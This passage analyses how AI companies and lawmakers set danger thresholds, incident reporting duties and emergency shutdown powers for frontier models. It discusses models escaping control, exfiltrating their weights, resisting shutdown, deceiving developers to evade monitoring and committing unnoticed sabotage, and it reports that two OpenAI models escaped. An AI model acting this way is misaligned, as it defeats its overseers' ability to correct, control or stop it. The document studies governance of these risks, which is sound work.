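Meta came closest to defining danger by outcomes. In its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, it listed a few catastrophes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then identified scenarios that could produce them. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of those scenarios, Meta classed it as critical and was to stop developing it. A model that gave significant help, but not enough to carry out the scenario, was high-risk, and Meta was to hold back its release.

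OpenAI acknowledges that its five criteria were partly inspired by Meta's framework. Meta's list already included "instantaneous or irremediable", and OpenAI added "measurable". Asking whether a model uniquely enables a catastrophe focuses on the harm, but evaluators can't observe the catastrophe, so they still have to test what the model can do and compare it with what people could manage without it. Meta therefore chose what to look for based on outcomes, but relied on capability evidence to make the decision, like everyone else.

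### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

Tests often can't show which side of a threshold a model is on. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also explains that a poor result on some of its tests can help rule out an ability, but a good result doesn't establish that the model has it.

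Suppose, as a made-up example, that there is a 20% chance before testing that a new model could really help a beginner make a weapon. Suppose also that a model with that ability passes a quiz on laboratory methods 95% of the time, and a model without it passes 50% of the time.

If the new model fails the quiz, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 20% to about 2%, and the company can reasonably move on. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 32%. If models in general improve, so that even those without the dangerous ability pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the chance only from 20% to about 21%, so the company learns almost nothing from it.

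Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of its quick tests for biological risks, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing these tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In these cases, the company applied the stricter safeguards despite the uncertainty.

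Treating an inconclusive test result as a crossed threshold shifts the burden of proof from showing danger to showing safety. If a threshold applies only after danger is proven, a company can release a model whose tests are inconclusive. Under the "cannot rule out" practice, the company needs evidence that the model is safe before it can omit the safeguards. As in the release decision, the company can correct excessive caution by lifting the controls later, but it can't get back a stolen copy of a dangerous model.

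In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI based its conclusion about Astra on a few days of internal results and on expert assessments, and published the conclusion the next day.

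The company moved work on the model into isolated environments with restricted network access, strengthened protection of the weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. It also paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

That was a partial pause. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, whereas the August measures were meant to let development continue safely. OpenAI might say that it had never found Astra to be Critical, or that the new controls were the missing standard. The first answer would be hard to reconcile with its own practice of treating a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out. The second would mean that it wrote the standard in the same few days it needed it. The threshold did lead to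 real precautions within days, but OpenAI still had considerable freedom to decide what the "then" part of its commitment required.

Treating a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise becomes less useful as models improve. If tests can no longer rule out danger, every new model counts as dangerous and the threshold no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty was enough to justify its own safeguards but was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act.

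### Anthropic's move from thresholds to reports

Anthropic's first policy tied each level of ability to an "AI Safety Level", a set of required safeguards. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels, so the company would have to stop if those measures weren't ready.

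The tests had already become less fixed by then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company gave up prespecified tests and instead asked its staff to make a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold. It explained that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or prove too cautious. It also turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint", which prompts further testing but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards, because it had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind didn't need them. Six months later, OpenAI also concluded that this group of abilities, which includes resistance to shutdown, shouldn't automatically trigger safeguards, and moved it into a Research Category.

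Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it gave up the unconditional commitment. It gave three reasons. First, preset levels of ability had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Second, governments had acted slowly on AI safety, whereas Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade them and other companies to act too. Third, a company couldn't meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judges that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help.

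Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful company could leave the developers with the weakest protections to set the pace. It considered defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but said this would undermine the intent of the policy. It said the old system had some success, because the need to meet the third safety level, which it activated in May 2025, had pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons.

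The new policy keeps capability thresholds but attaches them mainly to recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Its own plans are more modest, and consist of public goals on which it grades its progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed one of these goals in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was to develop an automated way of finding holes in its filters that at least matched the outside hackers it pays to look for them. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations that depend on what its competitors are doing, and says it may pause in others.

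Anthropic's main new tool is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers what the models can do, how they tend to behave, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. This comes closer to judging outcomes than the old thresholds did, because a capable model behind strong safeguards can count as low-risk. But Anthropic hasn't stated how much risk is acceptable, so the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide.

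One of the four thresholds in the 2026 policy combines how AI systems are deployed, what they can do, and what could result. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting alone and of subterfuge. Together, these features must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely. The policy accordingly heads the column "Capability or usage threshold".

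Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage, presumably because engineers can repair a tampered training run if they find out about it in time. This makes a vague condition more concrete, since a company can work on how likely its staff are to notice sabotage. But staff might notice at once that a model had sent its weights to strangers and still be unable to do anything about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats.

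In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI gives the change a mixed review. It values the reports and published goals for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate replacements. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep.

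That last judgment is sound if Anthropic really would have broken the old promise, but the new policy, even if more honest, is harder for outsiders to challenge. Under the old policy, they could accuse the company of crossing a line without the promised safeguards. Now an outsider who disagrees with a Risk Report has to argue that Anthropic weighed the evidence badly, usually without seeing all of it.

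### A threshold defined by its effects

Anthropic's capability threshold for automated research is partly defined by outcomes. Models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is a conventional test of ability. The threshold is also crossed if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

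Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a baseline year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two ninefold gains, for a combined 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic has admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". It revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision addressed the case where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count, because it wanted to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and a level trend might continue.

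Outside reviewers then disagreed about whether the company had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a yearly gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2, and it is hard to believe that anyone could measure the difference reliably. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating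 AI research right now*, concluded from METR's wider investigation that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Readers can't easily settle the dispute themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, and it adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

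On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in a revised prospectus that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered a single model, while the prospectus covered where the research is heading. Anthropic had also acknowledged that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Relying on forecasts instead of measurements avoids that delay, but outsiders can't check the forecasts.

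Crossing the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of the company's AI development, systematic checks on how its models behave, and Risk Reports that outside experts review. On November 30, however, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the decision, still describes a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the delay will last six weeks and that Amodei may extend it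 "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

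## What triggers duties and emergency powers in law?

Anthropic wrote its own threshold for automated research, judged whether it had crossed it, and chose what to do next. A law takes some of these decisions away from the company. Lawmakers must decide who has to comply, what counts as danger, and when an official may intervene, and they tend to use a different test for each. The laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 usually use training compute to determine who must comply, and they define danger by describing serious harm. The main disagreement is over when an official may intervene, especially how sure the official must be that harm is coming before ordering a company to stop.

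### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because testing for this takes time and the results can be disputed, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it, which can be before training ends.

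The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. A provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel, based on factors such as test results and the number of business users. Compute's role in the Act is close to the one Koessler and colleagues proposed.

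The Act defines systemic risk partly by effects. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale. But it must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. If an agent wiped a power company's control records through an ordinary mistake, the damage could be serious and permanent without being a systemic risk in this sense, because much weaker models can make the same mistake.

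The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail than the Act. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Appendix 1 of the Code's safety chapter lists characteristics that help to make a risk systemic, such as speed and the potential to set off further harms. Another is that the harm is difficult or impossible to reverse, which the Code describes as a persistent change that would take extraordinary effort or resources to repair, or that nobody could ever repair. The Code therefore treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, as Ruhl's account does.

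Irreversibility has a limited role at this stage, much as it does in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It helps a company decide which risks to examine, but a risk can be systemic without being irreversible. Every signatory must in any case examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which the Code defines in the same way as OpenAI does. The company must then set tiers for each risk by the model's capabilities, and may add propensities or estimates of risk. This helps explain why OpenAI, writing partly to meet EU requirements, graded loss of control by capability.

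After release, irreversibility matters more directly. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a first report on a serious incident within a period that depends on what happened:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

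The period starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. A failed power grid has a shorter deadline than a death, which makes sense because an infrastructure failure can spread and the authorities may still be able to contain it. The word "irreversible" doesn't suit such a short deadline very well. PocketOS's cloud provider needed days to discover that it could restore the deleted database, and a grid operator may take at least as long to learn whether its damage is permanent. A company could put off reporting beyond two days by saying that it was still finding out whether the damage was permanent, though a cautious one would report in time anyway.

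The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. These powers don't depend on a number of deaths or a sum of money. Restriction, withdrawal and recall concern the supply of a model to the EU market, so they are poorly suited to a danger that arises while a company is still using the model internally.

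### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets its compute threshold ten times higher. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, including publishing a safety framework. The framework must include thresholds, set by the developer rather than the law, for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

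It does define catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
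- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Evading control therefore counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably lead to mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. Whether anyone can repair the harm makes no difference. Destroying $1.1 billion worth of warehouses would meet the threshold even if the company could rebuild them within two years. Destroying an irreplaceable archive worth $10 million would not, and neither would a thousand separate incidents that each cost $5 million.

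Earlier versions of SB 53 gave capabilities a larger role. Legislators merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill became law. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The committee attributes these and other changes to opponents' concerns.

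A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The *FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in July 2026, uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the requirement of physical injury from two.

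| Critical safety incident | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes model weights without authorisation | Only if it leads to death or injury | Always |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Always | Always |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or injury | Always |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | If it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | If it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

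Suppose a model copies its weights from a company's servers to a rented machine abroad, and nobody is hurt. Few incidents are harder to undo, because the company cannot know how many further copies exist. The company would have five days to report the incident under the European Code, and it would be a critical safety incident under the FRONTIER Act. Under SB 53, it would count as one only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the model had simply used a network connection that someone forgot to close, the company would not have to report it to California.

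It makes sense to require reports of escapes and stolen weights before anyone is hurt, and to save the demanding standard of proof for decisions to suspend a model. A report burdens a company much less than an order to stop, and its purpose is to warn people early. SB 53's narrower approach does have some merit, because officials can usually establish whether someone was injured, whereas neither text defines "loss of control", which has no settled meaning. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, suggests that any model that breaks out of its test environment would qualify. On that reading, a developer that runs thousands of tests might have to report many trivial escapes.

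### Why compute decides who must comply

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can check it. A coverage test based on outcomes would do badly on all three criteria. Before training, a developer can estimate how much computing power it will use, but it can't know whether the model will escape its control.

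Compute is an imperfect guide to risk. The opening findings of SB 53 state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation. For now, the law only encourages developers to report incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure and would let a Commerce Department official raise it by regulation, but not lower it. The official would have to take into account better algorithms, which let developers do more with each operation and are therefore a reason to lower the threshold. If developers learned to build a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

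Above the compute threshold, the bill adds tiers based on revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Licensed outside organisations would assess whether very large developers reduce risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of both. This is a kind of risk threshold, although the acceptable level of risk rises with the expected benefits.

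### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

SB 53 lets officials collect reports and seek penalties, but doesn't give them the power to switch off a model. The FRONTIER Act would. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". As LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* records, the bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The procedure would work as follows:

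1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must then decide the case within 30 days, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
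3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding that sets out the facts.
4. A final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

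If a developer requests a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain before the provisional order lapses. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order unless the facts are materially different. A developer that disobeys an order risks a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeys one could go to prison for up to ten years.

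An order could shut down the whole model, bar particular users or uses, or allow the model to run only with certain safeguards. This lets an official respond to how a model is deployed as well as to the model itself. The server agent from the start of this report, for example, might keep working for its customers but lose its permission to delete backups. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models that a developer trains substantially on its outputs. Without that provision, a company could fine-tune a suspended model slightly and release it under a new name.

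The provisional order temporarily restricts the developer to keep later options open. A 45-day suspension does limited harm if the model turns out to be safe, and the deadlines put pressure on the Secretary to find out whether it is. A suspension would be much less useful if it began after the developer had published the weights.

The bill defines its trigger loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material risk of harm. Read literally, this requires the risk to be present or close, even if the harm is far off. A model that might help someone build a weapon three years from now arguably presents such a risk today. A court might instead give "imminent" its everyday meaning and require the harm itself to be near.

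This difference could decide most real cases. On the literal reading, the Secretary could suspend almost any highly capable model that lacked adequate safeguards, so the test would be close to a capability threshold. On the everyday reading, the Secretary would have to wait for signs that an attack or an escape was about to cause a disaster. The bill also doesn't say how probable a "material" risk must be. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths averages 100 deaths, which is above 50, but the bill doesn't use averages, and a Secretary and a developer could reasonably disagree about whether 1% is enough.

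### Anthropic's draft and the role of the courts

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Reuters attributes the news to three people who knew of the effort (*Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic confirmed the draft and called it a version of proposals it had published in June (*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

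Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, objects that no publicly known AI safety incident has reached this level. That is true of the harm those incidents caused, but the threshold applies to future harm, so the comparison isn't quite right. A model could evade its developer's controls without doing harm, and this could still be evidence that a much worse escape was imminent.

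The larger difference from the FRONTIER Act is who decides. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department couldn't suspend a model itself and would have to persuade a federal court to do it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The same evidence could therefore lead to different results under the two bills. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model would stop while the parties argued, and the court would later review only whether the Secretary had acted reasonably and lawfully. Under Anthropic's draft, the court would block the model only after concluding for itself that the danger was real.

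The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model. In the earlier example about publishing a model's weights, this would be like counting the 2 units the developer loses by waiting but not the 80 it might lose by publishing. The omission may matter less because the court would have to accept that there was a risk of disaster before it could block anything. But judges would still be weighing definite harms against a danger that the draft doesn't tell them how to value.

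Officials can use an emergency power only if they learn about the danger in time. Anthropic's draft relies on independent evaluators, who would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. AI companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. Hashim points out that the evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. This seems a serious flaw because the Commerce Department must make a detailed case in court and would rely heavily on what evaluators chose to look for.

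Anthropic's approach is easier to defend than its critics tend to allow, because a government that can suspend a company's main product at short notice can also threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety. Hashim himself describes the draft as written by a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer generally couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one, unless it argued that the law was unconstitutional. It could therefore lose up to 45 days of business over a determination that no judge had reviewed.

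Both concerns are reasonable, and a bill could address both. For instance, it could let the Secretary suspend a model immediately for a week or two and then require a court's approval to continue, though neither text does this. Under such a bill, the government could act before an irreversible harm occurred, and a company with a good case wouldn't have to wait 45 days for a judge.

Anthropic has accepted some of the criticism. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company will rewrite the part that overrides state laws because its wording was "not precise enough". Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, also said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company shouldn't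 offer lawmakers such a weak starting point even if it hopes for more. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

### Kill switches

A power to order a shutdown is useless if the company can't carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bipartisan House bill of July 2026, covers both the power and the technical capacity. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), leading developers would have to build the capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems. Human control would be a standing requirement, like brakes on a car, whether or not anyone had found a particular model dangerous. The requirement doesn't settle whether a switch would work on a system that resisted it.

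The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The department would consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped.

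California may create a similar power. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises recommendations for strengthening the state's AI laws that Governor Gavin Newsom released on November 18, 2026. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) mentions this power in its headline. The governor's summary doesn't specify what would count as an emergency.

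California also wants the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. A company could reach the cap without harming anyone, so this trigger comes much earlier than one based on 50 casualties. The cap would require a way to measure self-improvement, and the dispute over Anthropic's own research threshold suggests people would struggle to agree on one. "Without human input" may be easier to check, but a company could avoid meeting that condition by having an employee approve each step without reading it.

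These are still recommendations. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting obligations on developers, so California's mandatory testing would probably be blocked. A state shutdown order might survive because it isn't clearly in any of those categories. Hashim notes that Anthropic's draft goes further and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

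### Who may order a shutdown, and of what?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The bills support much of this criticism, although they are vague on different points.

The FRONTIER Act is clear about who decides, but it conflicts with competing bills. It would make the Commerce Secretary's order the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws could authorise such action only if they expressly referred to the relevant section of the Act. If Congress also passed the AI Kill Switch Act without adding such a reference, Homeland Security's new power might be unenforceable in exactly the cases it was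 meant for. A developer that received orders from both departments during an emergency could go to court over which one to obey.

Whether an order can shut off a model depends on where the model is running. The FRONTIER Act's orders bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. This should be enough for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers. But if the developer has already published the weights, someone who downloaded them and runs them independently is probably not acting together with the developer, so the order would stop the developer but not that person's copy.

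The proposals agree more on how large a harm would justify a shutdown than on how near or likely it must be. SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft all use the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but none sets a minimum probability. An official would have to act before the casualties occurred, using an estimate of how likely they were. Although these texts define the danger by outcomes, the evidence for an order would mostly be about what the model can do, how it has behaved and who has access to it.

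A ban doesn't require predicting a particular disaster, but it must define what it prohibits. Klaassen and Frazier cite a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Such a ban can work only if developers can tell before training whether a planned system would count as superintelligent. This problem, which Von Wendt also faced in 2022, helps explain why so many laws use compute instead.

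### Triggers compared

| Law or proposal | Who must comply | What counts as danger | What permits intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Large-scale effects specific to the most advanced capabilities | The Commission can demand safeguards after a "serious and substantiated concern", and can seek restriction or recall |
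| SB 53 (California law) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | No shutdown power; critical safety incidents trigger reports |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties at higher revenue and spending | The same scale of harm, from a similar list | The Commerce Secretary finds a "present or impending" catastrophic risk |
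| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | In the June proposals: above 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | The same scale of harm, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control | A federal court agrees that the risk is foreseeable and imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal bill) | Developers of the most advanced systems | Catastrophic harm | Homeland Security orders emergency action after consulting other officials |
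| California's recommendations (November 2026) | All AI companies, for the baseline standards | Dangerous models and unchecked self-improvement | The state declares that an emergency requires a shutdown, or caps self-improvement |

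## Can a rule defined by outcomes act before the harm happens?

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill both define danger by deaths and damage, yet both expect officials to act before anyone dies. In September 2025, a lawyer described an extreme version of this problem in a post on the forum LessWrong, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. Some proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) define it as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. If a law prohibits what causes extinction, the lawyer argues, nobody can establish a violation until extinction has happened, when no court would be left to hear the case.

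The lawyer concludes that the law must prohibit precursors, which are measurable conditions that come before a harm and make it possible. The post lists, only as illustrations, three AI abilities that a ban might cover: copying itself without help, acquiring resources on a large scale and deceiving people systematically.

The lawyer cites three existing regimes to show that the law can act before harm happens, and two of them support the argument. Under European data protection law, a regulator can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has broken in. Under US export controls, supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence whatever the supplier intended. The third regime, European product liability, doesn't support the argument. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took every care, but only after somebody has suffered damage, so the law removes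 the need to prove fault without acting any earlier.

The objection defeats a rule that applies only after the outcome has occurred. It is weaker against the definition the lawyer quotes, which covers AI that *could* lead to extinction, because a danger exists before the event. Reckless driving, for example, is an offence even if the driver hits no one. The main problem with "could lead to extinction" is proving it. A developer would deny that its model could cause extinction, a critic would reply that almost any advanced model might, and a judge would have nothing to measure.

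The lawyer accepts that ordinary law is full of vague terms, but argues that society can recover from a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter and couldn't recover from one about extinction. Companies would also do as much as they could without clearly breaking a vague ban, as multinationals do with tax law. The lawyer guesses that multinationals get away with about 80% of what tax law was meant to prevent.

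### What the nuclear rules limit

The lawyer's post presents nuclear arms control as a better model. The lawyer writes that nuclear treaties ban specific things with clear limits, not "whatever weapons might end humanity". The limits in the post are real, but they come from three different kinds of rule, only one of which is a treaty ban.

| Limit cited in the post | Kind of rule | What it does |
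|---|---|---|
| No nuclear test of any yield | Treaty ban, in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 | Prohibits every nuclear explosion, though the treaty had not entered into force when the post appeared |
| 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium | Safeguards measure of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Helps inspectors plan their checks, so that they would notice if enough material for a bomb went missing |
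| A missile that can carry 500 kg over 300 km | Export-control guideline of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement between governments | Creates a strong presumption against exporting such missiles, but leaves members free to build their own |

A country can lawfully hold far more than 8 kg of plutonium. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, holds tonnes of it under inspection. The central ban is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. The treaty contains none of these numbers and doesn't define a nuclear weapon. Inspectors use the numbers to help check whether a country is keeping its promise.

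Nuclear law therefore defines the danger separately from the conditions that trigger action. The analogy supports the lawyer's claim that a ban needs measurable precursors to be enforceable, but not the stronger claim that the ban must consist of them.

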